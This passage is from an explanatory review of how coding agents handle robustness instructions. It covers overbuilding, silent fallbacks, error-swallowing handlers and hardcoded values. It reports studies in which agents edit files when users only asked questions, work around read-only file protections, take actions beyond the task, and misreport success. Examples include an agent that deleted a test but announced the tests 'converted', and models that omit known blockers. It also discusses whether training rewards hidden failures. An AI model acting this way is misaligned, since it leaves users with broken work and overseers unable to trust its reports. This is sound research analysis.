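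Writing out the requirements raised robustness more, to 25.24. The remaining improvement from ArchCode, about 16 points, came from selecting among several candidate programs, so a user who asks for only one program doesn't get it.

All these robustness scores depend on a choice that Han and colleagues made about what a program should do with a bad input. It passes their tests if it returns a value such as `None` (Python's value for "nothing"), an empty list or `False`, and fails if it raises an exception. Suppose a function that removes vowels from text is given the number 123. A simple version raises an exception, because Python can't go through a number letter by letter. HumanEval-NFR counts this as a failure, although Shore, who wants programs to fail fast, would presumably approve.

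This makes the jump from 4.21 to 40.86 hard to interpret. ArchCode's worked example tells the model to print an error message and return `None` when an input is invalid, which is the behaviour the tests reward. The general instruction gives no hint of this. Han and colleagues also used ArchCode to draft the benchmark's new tests, and three of them then checked and corrected the quality tests by hand. Some of the gain must therefore come from ArchCode and the tests using the same convention for invalid inputs. The result is still good evidence for the narrower claim that a model told what to do with invalid inputs is much more likely to do it.

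Returning `False` can also hide a failure. If the triangle function received a word instead of a length and returned `False`, the caller would conclude that the triangle has no right angle. The reliability score can hide even more failures because it ignores whether answers are correct. It tests only for the "never crash" reading of the instruction, so the invoice program that converts yen at a rate of 1.0 would pass.

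The lists show how much a model decides when it fills in missing requirements. Han and colleagues print two for a function that converts a whole number to binary and puts "db" at each end. When the worked example covered only speed, the model wrote that a negative number should get a minus sign. When the example covered the other qualities, including robustness, the model wrote that a negative number should produce `None`. These are different functions, and a user might want either one.

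Given −5, the speed version returns `dbb101db` and the other returns `dbdb`. Both results violate the requirements that the model had just listed, and neither program signals a problem. A reader can at least check the program against the written list.

Models were also poor at predicting what should happen in edge cases. Han and colleagues ran HumanEval's reference solutions on the tests that ArchCode had generated. The solutions passed 89% of the tests for general behaviour but only 49% of those for edge cases. On CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, the reference solutions passed 64% and 18%. A failed test shows that the model predicted different behaviour from the reference solution's, though the reference solution doesn't necessarily do what a user would want with an input that the description leaves out.

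### Requests in real projects

Benchmark prompts put the quality request beside a small problem. In real projects, a coding agent (a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task) may have to find such a request among many others. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined logging in 4,550 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that agents had made to 81 open-source projects. Logs are the messages a program records about its own work, and they matter for robustness because a log entry is often the only record of an error that didn't stop the program.

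People rarely asked for logging. Written instructions were visible for 1,308 of the pull requests, either in the issue that described the task or in a file of standing instructions for agents. Only 61 of those pull requests (4.7%) had instructions that mentioned logging.

The paper's headline result is that agents failed to comply with constructive logging requests 67% of the time. That figure appears to rest on 15 pull requests whose issues mentioned logging, of which the agents complied with five. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate runs from about 15% to 58%. Two of the 15 asked the agent to remove logging, and without them, the agents complied with five of 13. Agents did no better with detailed requests, meeting three of the 11 that specified things like files or log levels and two of the four that said something like "add logs". These numbers are too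 small to show that detail doesn't help.

Agents did even worse with the standing instructions, meeting three of 36 requests to add logging. Ouatiti and colleagues caution that some agents may never have received these files. Some of the changes may also have given the agent nothing to log, since a standing rule to record errors wouldn't apply to a spelling correction. The files also contained ten requests to remove temporary logging, all from one project. The agents' final code complied with all ten, but it would also have complied if the agents had never added any temporary logging.

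Overall, agents changed logging in 14.8% of the pull requests with a logging instruction and 20.8% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. In RobuNFR, by contrast, every model added many handlers when the prompt asked for them. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, but a line in a project's instruction file is easier to miss than a request in the same prompt as a ten-line function. Writing "all code must be robust" in such a file may not have the same effect as it did in a benchmark.

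People made 72.5% of the later fixes to logging in code written by agents, mostly by editing the code themselves rather than asking for changes in review.

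## Checks, features and changes nobody asked for

Some of the protection a model adds is what the user would have wanted. The rest is overbuilding, which means adding checks, options or structure that neither the request nor its context calls for.

### A test for overbuilding

The request calls for an addition if the code can't do what the user asked without it. The context calls for one if the surrounding code, the data or the project's rules give a reason for it, such as an invalid input that can really arrive. Context includes anything the model could have looked up, so more can be expected of a coding agent that can open the whole project than of a model that sees a single function. A robustness instruction extends the request to cover any failure that can actually happen.

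Suppose a model working on the invoice job adds a check for an invoice with no currency:

```python
if invoice.currency is None:
    continue
```

If the database refuses to store an invoice without a currency, the second line can never run. The check prevents no failure, so it is overbuilding even if the user said "must not fail". If the invoices come from spreadsheets that customers fill in, the job does need a check, but this one is inadequate because it skips the invoice without telling anyone.

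A retry around the call to the rate service is easier to justify, because the service does time out and "must not fail" covers timeouts. But if `get_rate` already makes three attempts, a second retry loop around it can raise the total to nine, and nothing in the context justifies the extra attempts.

Adding an option such as `max_attempts` is overbuilding as long as the invoice job is its only user and always sets it to 3. It becomes reasonable when a second program needs a different number, or if the project keeps all such numbers in a settings file. Each on/off option doubles the number of configurations that someone may have to test, so five options produce 32 configurations.

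The model might also rewrite `format_invoice`, the function next to `get_rate`. If `format_invoice` depends on what `get_rate` returns and the new version returns something different, the requested change requires this second edit. Otherwise, the model has edited code outside the requested change, which is a different problem from adding unnecessary code within it. A needless check in `get_rate` makes the change take longer to review, while a rewrite elsewhere can break working code. An agent that runs commands can also delete files or publish code, which the user may be unable to undo.

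The studies below show what agents add or change without a robustness instruction. None of them tests the effect of varying one, but such an instruction may lead agents to add or change even more, much as RobuNFR's explicit requests increased the number of error handlers.

### What Anthropic tells users to forbid

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of the company's Claude models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to overengineer by adding extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. The guide includes an instruction users can paste into their prompts, which forbids new features and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) beyond the request, comments on code the model didn't change, and helper functions for one-time operations. The instruction also says "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation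 for scenarios that can't happen" and tells the model to validate data only at the system's boundaries, where it arrives from users or outside services.

For the invoice job, this rule mostly gives the same result as the test above. The rate service is outside the system, so the program should handle its timeouts, but it should trust a currency that the database guarantees. The rule is harder to apply when nothing enforces the guarantee, for example when every current caller supplies a currency but a future one might not.

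Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a similar instruction for a newer model, to prevent unrequested tidying at higher effort settings. The instruction also forbids feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) where the model could change the code instead.

The general guide's next sample prompt, which is meant to stop hardcoding, ends with "The solution should be robust, maintainable, and extendable." A user who pastes in both prompts tells the model to make the code robust and extendable but not to design for hypothetical future requirements. Anthropic gives no figures for how often its models overengineer or how well the instruction against it works.

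### Testing a prompt against defensive code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tested a prompt much like Anthropic's. In this benchmark, agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 steps, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint for each program, the agent writes code from a specification. At each later one, it receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. One program starts as a tool that searches Python files, and later checkpoints add more languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes.

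The researchers tracked two signs of decline. One is verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. In one example, the program checks whether a file has any search matches and skips it if there are none, just before a line that adds the file's matches to a longer list. The check is unnecessary because adding an empty list changes nothing.

The other measure, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. Each function f has a mass,

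mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where SLOC is its number of lines and CC its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points plus one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, for a mass of 200, and ten functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines, for a mass of 20 each. Its erosion is 200/400 = 0.5.

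Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the attempts at a problem and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, against 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. The verbosity gap may come partly from the measure itself, since the researchers wrote its patterns with agents' habits in mind. The growth in verbosity came almost entirely from duplicated code, while the density of lines matching the patterns barely changed. The code therefore got worse over time mostly through copying, and these results provide little evidence about extra checks.

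The prompt against overengineering instructed agents to minimise "extra defensive checks or try/catch blocks that are abnormal", along with trivial wrappers, single-use variables and heavy nesting. The researchers tested it on three OpenAI models. Each cell gives the result with the plain prompt, then with this one.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with every test passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
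| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2 → 11.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7 → 9.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8 → 9.2 |

The code was much cleaner from the start, but its quality generally still declined at about the same rate. Only GPT 5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The agents also solved fewer checkpoints, by 2.4 percentage points on average. Most of that drop came from GPT 5.5, which fell from 29 solved checkpoints to 18.

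The results don't establish that scores fell because the agents left out checks that the hidden tests required. Those tests include error cases, but the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests, which cover only behaviour the specification states or shows, also fell for all three models. A second prompt included the same warning about defensive checks, plus a request for a plan first and for all edge cases. With that prompt, the core share rose slightly, although full solutions fell by 3.6 points. Orlanski and colleagues list a single run for each of these models and prompts, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

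### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

Benchmarks have no user who might object to an addition. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions that developers had made public, from 1,639 code repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, then to discard those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

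The agent went beyond the request in 10.2% of the episodes, or about 1,640. At most 8% of sessions contained such an episode, and fewer did if some sessions had more than one. Violations of an explicit constraint were far more common, at 38.3%. The researchers attributed 67% of the overreach cases to the agent expanding the scope of the task, but this adds little because they already define overreach as when the agent "takes actions beyond the stated scope".

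Some agents given a narrow task added infrastructure nobody had requested. Others treated a question as an instruction to change something. When one developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape, the agent changed the document's proportions to remove the landscape format, although the developer had wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

The study also found real cases like the needless null check, in which agents added edge-case checks for data the program had already validated, even though the developer had asked them to keep the scripts minimal. Tang and colleagues counted these cases as breaking a constraint, so the 10.2% figure leaves out some overbuilding.

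The study also leaves out every addition that the developer accepted, missed or quietly deleted. The filter removed about 2,060 candidate episodes in which the agent had supposedly done something unrequested, because the developer showed no dissatisfaction. That is more than the number of overreach cases that remained. Some of those additions may have been welcome and others unnoticed, so the study can't show how often agents overbuild.

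### Actions outside the request

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured what agents do beyond the task rather than how much code they write for it. They built 500 harmless tasks containing traps. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the production passwords. A run counts as overeager if the agent changes something or reads sensitive data without authority to do so. The researchers kept only tasks on which a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a reckless one, so the results don't describe ordinary work.

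The best-known result comes from a separate set of 76 tasks, each with two versions of the prompt that were identical except that only one stated what the agent was authorised to do. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on the model GLM-4.6, it was overeager in none of the tasks with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Leaving out the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% on MiniMax-M2.7.

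The effect is probably smaller in general. The difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6 in the set of 500, where the wording, files and traps also varied. The software around the model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that tends to stop and ask.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 recorded sessions of real coding work partway through. They had another model continue each one by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. A judge model rated the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. Testing three agents' models in three scenarios produced 900 audits.

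In one scenario the user asked questions, such as "why is this slow?", but never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one audit the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail. The model agreed this was a mistake, edited three files and made a further change the user had never mentioned.

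These rates depend on what counts as an edit. A person who checked ten of the audits disagreed with the judge model on three, and in all three the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Weighting the ten audits to represent the full set puts the person's agreement with the judge's positive verdicts at about 55%. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule, which counts such changes as edits. That is defensible, but the rate of edits that affect a program could be only slightly more than half the reported rate.

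In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a read-only file. The models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. When the project's instructions said not to edit read-only files, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing this completely, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 audits. Many of the models may therefore have taken the protection for a fault to repair. As in Claude Code, stating a limit changed the agents' behaviour a great deal, and an instruction like "must not fail" doesn't state one.

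### How a "what if" becomes code

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) describe a case that shows how a worry led to an unrequested method. In their system, one agent writes the code, a second reviews it, and a third criticises the review. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all three roles.

The issue astropy-14182 asks for Astropy, a library for astronomers, to support a `header_rows` argument when writing tables in a certain text format. An agent working alone added the argument in a 24-line patch, which passed the hidden tests. In the three-agent version, the reviewer asked during planning, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic didn't object that this was out of scope, so the first agent added a `read()` method and removed a fixed value, `start_line=3`, that the existing code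 relied on. The resulting 32-line patch failed.

The question was sensible, though Qiu and Gill call this scope creep. Astropy's code for this format now has a `read()` method and no longer fixes `start_line` at 3, because the data begin further down when a table has more header rows. The issue was only about writing tables, but a library that can't read back what it writes has an obvious gap. By the test above, the context arguably called for the method, and the patch may have failed because the agent wrote it badly. Qiu and Gill don't report which change broke the tests.

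The case is still good evidence of how additions arise without anyone deciding to expand the task. The reviewer raised a possibility, the critic let it pass, and the first agent treated it as a requirement. A robustness instruction encourages a model to raise similar possibilities about every line of a program, and gives no rule for when to stop.

### The case for unrequested protection

Experienced engineers add protection without being asked, and users often rely on it. In Li and colleagues' comparison, most of the problems in the models' code were missing checks that the human developers had written. The mail reader Pine, one of the programs Rinard and colleagues studied, couldn't start if the mailbox held a single message with an unusual sender field, because the code lacked a check that few people would think to ask for.

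The "what if" questions in Qiu and Gill's system also helped more often than they hurt. The system solved 75.2% of 500 issues, 18 more than an agent working alone (71.6%), but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

Costs also favour caution. Suppose a needless check costs 10 euros over its lifetime in reading and testing, while a missing currency that gets through costs 5,000 euros. The check is worth adding if the chance that it will ever be needed is above 10/5,000, or 0.2%, so a model that puts that chance at 1% should add it. This assumes that the check prevents the loss, which the version with `continue` wouldn't do, because the invoice would still go missing. The calculation also covers only one check, and a reviewer who has to read 200 of them may overlook the one that is wrong.

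Some precautions are hard to classify, even considering their drawbacks. Anthropic lists "defensive git-branch backups", spare copies of a project's code, among the unrequested actions that Claude Fable 5 occasionally takes. A backup is easy to make and delete, and many careful programmers would make one before a risky edit. But the user didn't ask for it, and someone may later have to work out what the extra copy is for.

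However, extra code doesn't guarantee protection where it matters. In SlopCodeBench, the pass rate on error-handling tests fell from 80.1% to 62.2% as agents extended their programs, while the programs grew more verbose. An agent can write an invoice job that checks whether a currency is present, which the database already guarantees, but doesn't handle an outage of the rate service.

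## Fallbacks and suppressed errors that hide failure

A badly chosen exception handler can do more harm than a needless check, which mostly wastes a reviewer's time. The handler may let the program continue with a wrong result after an error that would otherwise have stopped it. In the invoice job, invoices that would have failed with an error fail silently instead, which makes the job look more reliable.

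### How a handler hides an error

In Python, a handler can name the kind of exception it catches. The invoice programs caught only `TimeoutError`. The more general `except Exception` catches almost anything that can go wrong, including the programmer's own mistakes. Suppose the job falls back to yesterday's rate, but with a broad handler and a misspelt word:

```python
try:
    rate = get_rate(invoice.curency)
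except Exception:
    rate = yesterday[invoice.currency]
```

An invoice has no `curency`, so Python raises an exception before the program contacts the rate service. With `except TimeoutError`, the job would crash on the first invoice and the developer would find the mistake in minutes. The broad handler instead gives all 1,000 invoices yesterday's rate every night, although the developer meant the fallback only for the 2% of calls that time out.

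Default values cause a different problem. Programmers who use coding agents often complain about functions like this one, which looks up a price in a database:

```python
def get_price(item):
    try:
        return database.price(item)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("No price found, using 0")
        return 0
```

If the connection drops, the price lookup function returns 0, which is also the price of a free item, so the calling code can't tell the two apart. Suppose 1% of lookups fail and one item in 1,000 really is free. Out of 100,000 lookups, 1,000 return 0 because they failed and 99 because the item is free, so about 91% of the zeros are wrong.

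The function can also hide a permanent bug. If its query names a table that doesn't exist, every lookup fails, but a test that only checks for a number still passes. The warning in the log helps only if somebody reads it. Returning `None` instead of 0 would distinguish a failed lookup from a real result of 0. A caller that didn't check for `None` would probably crash when it did arithmetic on the result. The crash would be some distance from the original fault, but the failure would be visible.

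The same kind of handler around a write can report success for work that never happened:

```python
def save_invoice(invoice):
    try:
        database.save(invoice)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Could not save invoice")
    return "ok"
```

The caller receives "ok" whether or not the database stored the invoice, and may then delete the original. Any retry logic in the calling code will also never run, because the handler makes every save appear to succeed.

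*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) uses a function much like `save_invoice` to explain failure truthfulness, which means that a system's outputs accurately represent whether it succeeded or failed internally. In terms of the three outcomes, a program has this property if P(silent failure) is zero. Failure truthfulness is separate from correctness. A job that crashes on the first invoice every night has this property but is useless, while `save_invoice` lacks it but gives correct results as long as the database works.

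### Fallbacks in a prototype

A fallback can replace a whole method as well as a single value. *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* describes how Goedecke asked OpenAI's agent Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. A natural choice is the Louvain method, which finds clusters of closely linked items in a network. According to Goedecke, an agent given such a task usually adds a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the main one fails. The wiki gets groups either way, so its developer may not know which method produced them.

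In his other examples, an app may show a fixed reply when its request to an AI model fails, code that collects data from another service may fill part of it with placeholder data, and a clever spam detector may fall back to a list of keywords.

Goedecke finds this most frustrating in prototypes, where the developer judges an idea by its results without reading the code line by line. Suppose readers approve of 80% of the Louvain method's groups and 40% of the alphabetical ones. If the Louvain method fails in half of the runs, the developer measures 60% and may abandon a good idea. If it fails in every run, the score will stay at 40% however the developer adjusts the method's settings.

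These are one engineer's impressions of Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. They illustrate the problem but include no counts to show how common it is. Goedecke also thinks fallbacks are easy to strip out of production code before submitting it. That is true once a developer has noticed them, but a working fallback produces no error to alert the developer.

The alphabetical fallback is sometimes acceptable. On the finished wiki, a dull grouping may do less harm than an empty page, and the threshold for fallbacks given earlier rests on that comparison. In a test of the Louvain method, however, the fallback makes the result meaningless.

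### A scan of 1,910 files

Parris tried to measure how often such code occurs. His tool, AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit), examines source code without running it. Its 15 checks, 13 of them automated, include ones for handlers that swallow exceptions, fallbacks scattered through the code, and functions whose `None` could mean either "nothing there" or "something failed".

In his main comparison, he scanned 955 files from coding agents and 955 from people. The agents' files came from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests. For the human files, he collected 1,636 candidates from GitHub pull requests with no signs of AI use, then matched them to the agents' files by programming language and size.

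| What the scanner reported | Agents' files | People's files |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| JavaScript only | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python only | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript only | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| Exception-handling failures | 263 | 185 |
| Failures from relaxed safety outside production | 23 | 13 |
| Fallback failures | 33 | 35 |
| Ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |
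| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

The agents' files had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings as the human files, and they had more in all three languages. The difference was concentrated in exception handling. If the counts for each check are numbers of files, as they appear to be, 27.5% of the agents' files failed the exception-handling check, compared with 19.4% of the human files. The human files did worse on background tasks, which suggests the scanner doesn't simply flag everything agents write.

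Fallbacks were about equally common in both groups. This doesn't support Goedecke's complaint, but it doesn't refute it either, because the check is rough and developers may have removed fallbacks before submitting the code, as he recommends.

Parris gives results for only six of the automated checks. He introduces the framework with the check for code that reports success after a failed operation, but he doesn't give results for it, so the comparison has no figure for functions like `save_invoice`.

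Parris is the only author, and he designed the scanner after working with agents on his own systems. He based its rules on the faults he expected agents to introduce, so the scanner may miss error-hiding patterns that are more typical of people. Its severity ratings are rules of thumb. He says some of the patterns it flags are harmless in context, but he doesn't report how many of the findings a human reviewer would confirm.

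The sampling is also uneven. Parris limited each project to four files, but this limit can only have applied to the human group, because the agents' 955 files came from 135 projects, about seven per project. The human files came from 279 projects. Files from one project tend to share habits, so a few careless projects could have raised the agents' total.

Parris's pilot study shows how much a few files can affect the results. It compared 300 files from each group and found a smaller difference than the main comparison did, with 0.267 high-severity findings per file for agents and 0.203 for people. Python was about even. People's TypeScript looked worse than the agents', but a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 human findings in that language. The agents' rate rose to 0.435 in the main comparison, even though their files came from AIDev in both studies.

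A count of findings per file also can't distinguish writing worse handlers from writing more of them. Suppose an agent writes ten handlers in a file and two swallow exceptions, while a person writes only one, which swallows exceptions. The agent's file gets twice as many findings, although only a fifth of its handlers are bad. Whether the agent's program fails silently more often depends on how often each handler runs and what would have happened without it, and a scan of the source can't determine either.

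The matched comparison is still reasonable evidence that agents' files contain more handlers that suppress errors, but much weaker evidence about the size of the difference. It provides no evidence about robustness instructions, because Parris didn't compare what the agents had been asked to do.

Asking a second model to review the code may not catch hidden failures. Parris gave three files from one of his systems to the model MiniMax-M2 and asked it to apply the scanner's checks. The scanner had recorded 22 failed checks in these files, and the model passed 17 of them. Parris concludes that models overlook hidden failures when they review code as well as when they write it. But he treats the scanner's results as correct, and nobody independently reviewed the 17 disagreements, so some may have been false alarms.

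### Failures missing from the agent's report

Even if the code has no error handler, an agent can hide a failure by leaving it out of its summary to the user. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them.

In one of these, the user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted one test because it couldn't convert it. It noted the removal in its reasoning but told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick. Someone who read only the summary would have thought all the old tests still existed. The 2% covers only severe cases, so including milder omissions would raise it.

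OpenAI has found a similar problem in its own models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

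A summary of the system card, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the models as more likely to "omit known obstacles". "Known" means that the models had come across the obstacle and still did not report it. A stronger model that is better at noticing problems therefore won't necessarily report more of them.

These tests measure what a model tells its user, not what its code does when something fails, but a misleading report can accompany code that hides a failure. Suppose an agent building the invoice job can't find the exchange-rate file. It creates a placeholder with every rate set to 1.0 and reports that the job is finished. The program then runs without errors, and neither its output nor the agent's summary gives the user a reason to look for the missing file.

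OpenAI also says that instructions it has added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions, so telling the model what to report can fix at least part of the problem.

### OpenAI's rule against silent defaults

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for the older GPT-5.3-Codex, includes a sample prompt for developers who build their own coding agents. The prompt tells the model to pass errors on or make them visible, and says "do not add broad try/catch blocks or success-shaped fallbacks." It also tells the model not to return early on invalid input without logging the problem or notifying someone, following the project's usual practice.

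Anthropic's sample instruction forbids error handling for situations that can't happen. A timeout can happen in the invoice job, so the instruction doesn't forbid a handler that sets the rate to 1.0. OpenAI's rule does, because a rate of 1.0 makes a failed call look like a successful one. But OpenAI's rule would allow a pointless check for a missing currency as long as the check reported what it found, so a developer worried about both problems would need both instructions.

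Read literally, OpenAI's wording forbids the outermost catch-all handler that Shore recommends, but the rest of the sentence suggests that this handler would be fine because it makes the error visible. The rule for invalid input is looser, because a line in a log file can satisfy it even if nobody on the project reads the log.

Other parts of the same prompt encourage the model to finish the task by telling it to deliver working code, fill in missing details with reasonable assumptions, and avoid ending with a question unless it is "truly blocked". An agent that can't reach the exchange-rate service has to decide whether it is blocked or made-up rates count as a reasonable assumption. The rule against success-shaped fallbacks should exclude made-up rates, if the model gives it more weight than the instructions to finish.

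OpenAI gives no figures for how well the rule works. It may have added the rule because its models wrote too many silent defaults, but it doesn't say so in the guide, and the prompt also includes warnings against many ordinary programming mistakes. Goedecke mentions a discussion in which users of the coding tool Cursor recommended repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times, but he says only that this supposedly works.

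### Could training reward hidden errors?

Parris and Goedecke both suspect that models learn this behaviour through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Parris calls his version the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis, while Goedecke offers his as a best guess.

The first is that crashes score badly. This is very likely true when the score comes from running the code, since a program that stops halfway usually fails its remaining tests. Parris is mainly concerned with scores from human raters, who would probably dislike a crash too.

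The next premise is that a plausible wrong result loses less than a crash. This depends on the test or the rater, as a small model shows. Let q be the share of scored runs in which the program's intended method fails. When that happens, let g be the probability that the grader accepts the fallback's result, and h the probability that it accepts an exception. If an accepted run scores 1 and any other run scores 0, adding the fallback changes the average score by

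q(g − h).

With q = 0.1, g = 0.3 and h = 0.05, the gain is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the fallback adds 25 successes per 1,000 runs. Training would tend to reinforce the fallback, even though the grader rejects its result 70% of the time. If the tests instead check that the program raises an exception when the method fails, h is larger than g and training discourages the fallback.

Some graders favour code that fails quietly. Han and colleagues' robustness tests, for example, favoured returning `None` over raising an exception. But those tests are part of a benchmark and don't show how AI companies score code in training.

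Lin and colleagues' results count against a simple version of the premise, since the extra handlers came with lower test scores. Short problems with valid inputs rarely raise errors for a handler to catch, so q in the formula is close to zero. A fallback then brings almost no gain, and each extra line could introduce a bug. Training could reward fallbacks only on tasks where errors occur, for example because a package is missing or the test machine has no internet connection. Coding agents encounter such errors much more often than models that write a single function.

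The last premise is that the model learns the difference in training tasks and applies it to users' code, where a silent failure can do real damage. Nobody has to intend this, and the model doesn't need a goal of deceiving anyone. GPT-4o had already been trained on human ratings, yet it wrote hardly any handlers when Lin and colleagues asked only for the function, so that training evidently didn't make it add them everywhere. But the problems were short and rarely needed handlers, so the result is weak evidence about longer programs.

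Parris's file comparison fits the hypothesis. OpenAI's findings about unreported obstacles fit it too, since a model rewarded for work that looks finished might well leave obstacles out of its report. Neither tests the hypothesis, though. Parris compared agents with people, not models with different training, and he says the evidence so far is observational.

### Copying people and guessing what they want

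Models may also have learned to hide errors by imitating human code, which makes up much of the text they train on before any reinforcement learning. About a fifth of the human files in Parris's comparison failed the exception-handling check, and Yuan and colleagues found bad human-written handlers behind the worst failures of distributed systems.

The agents' rate was higher than the rate in human code, but imitation could still explain it, because a model can exaggerate a habit that it copies. If 60% of programmers would use a broad handler around a certain kind of network call, a model that always writes the most common version would use one every time. Agents may also imitate tutorials and sample programs more than the mature projects that Parris used for comparison, or they may work on different tasks. His data can't rule out any of these explanations.

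Another possibility is that the model is making a sensible guess about an unclear request. Using yesterday's rate, for example, fits one plain reading of "must not fail". An agent told to fill in missing details and complete a working version may also be making a sensible guess.

This explains why a model would write a fallback but not why it would hide one. The batch could still finish with the affected invoices marked, so a model that interpreted the instruction sensibly would usually mark them or mention the fallback in its summary. Some models may treat a log entry as enough because they misjudge who reads the log, and they could make that mistake without ever being rewarded for hiding failures.

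The three explanations are compatible. A model could learn broad error handlers from human code, be rewarded for them in training, and then use them most when a request is vague. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If rewards are the main cause, AI companies need to change the tests they use in training. If vague requests are the main cause, users can help a good deal by stating what should happen when something fails.

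### Comparing models before and after training

Parris lists comparing models before and after training on human feedback as future work, which would help to separate these explanations. A useful version would compare two copies of one model, from just before and just after reinforcement learning. The earlier copy should already be able to follow instructions, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure the effect of learning to follow them.

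Both copies would write programs that depend on something that can fail, such as a file, a database or an exchange-rate service. The researchers would then run each program, make that part fail, and record whether the program gave a correct result, signalled the failure or failed silently. This would directly measure how the programs handle failure, which AIRA can only infer from the source code, and would avoid treating every broad handler as a fault.

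If reinforcement learning is responsible, the share of silent failures should be higher in the later copy. If the model learned the habit from human code, the earlier copy should already have it. Half of the prompts could also state what the program should do when the dependency fails. If both copies fail silently much less often on those prompts, that would suggest unclear requests cause much of the problem.

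The experiment doesn't have to be large. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% with the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect), each copy would need to write about 300 programs for different tasks. Halving the gap to five percentage points would roughly quadruple that number.

A difference between the copies would show that something in reinforcement learning mattered, but not that the penalty for crashing did. To test the penalty's role, the researchers could train two more copies on the same tasks with different scoring. The first copy's tests would never make a dependency fail on purpose, while the second's would do so regularly and give credit for a clear error message. If only the second copy learned to signal its failures, the scoring would be the likely cause. Adding "this must not fail" to a random half of the prompts would also measure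 the effect of a robustness instruction.

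## Hardcoded answers and the comparison with specification gaming

The rate of 1.0 in the invoice job is a hardcoded value as well as a fallback. A hardcoded value is written into the code instead of coming from a calculation, a settings file or an outside service. Most such values do no harm, and even 1.0 is sometimes the right exchange rate.

### Three kinds of fixed value

A legitimate constant never needs to change. If an invoice is already in euros, its rate is 1.0, and calling the exchange-rate service would only add the risk of a timeout. A job that handles old invoices in German marks can also hardcode 1.95583, because EU law permanently fixed the number of marks per euro at that value.

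A brittle assumption holds only on the machines or in the conditions its author had in mind. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, describe one in a patch for pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. The patch was meant to make pylint follow a standard, used mainly on Linux, for where programs keep a user's files. In one attempt, GPT-5 wrote code that checked for the user's setting and otherwise used the path `.local/share/pylint` in the home folder. That is a normal place on Linux but not on Windows or a Mac. The project's developers instead called a library that finds the usual folder on each system.

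Jiang and colleagues expect the fixed path to cause failures on other systems. That may be too strong, since Windows would probably let the program create the folder, though in an unexpected place. The two versions differ even on Linux, because the developers' version uses the folder for cached files, while GPT-5 chose the one for lasting data. The hidden tests may have rejected the patch for that reason.

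Jiang and colleagues found that hardcoding rarely explained a failure. Three models each tried 100 issues three times, and 243 of the 900 attempts failed. The researchers attributed nine of those failures, three per model, to hardcoding or similar bad practice. They examined only failures, so the count excludes any brittle assumptions in patches that passed.

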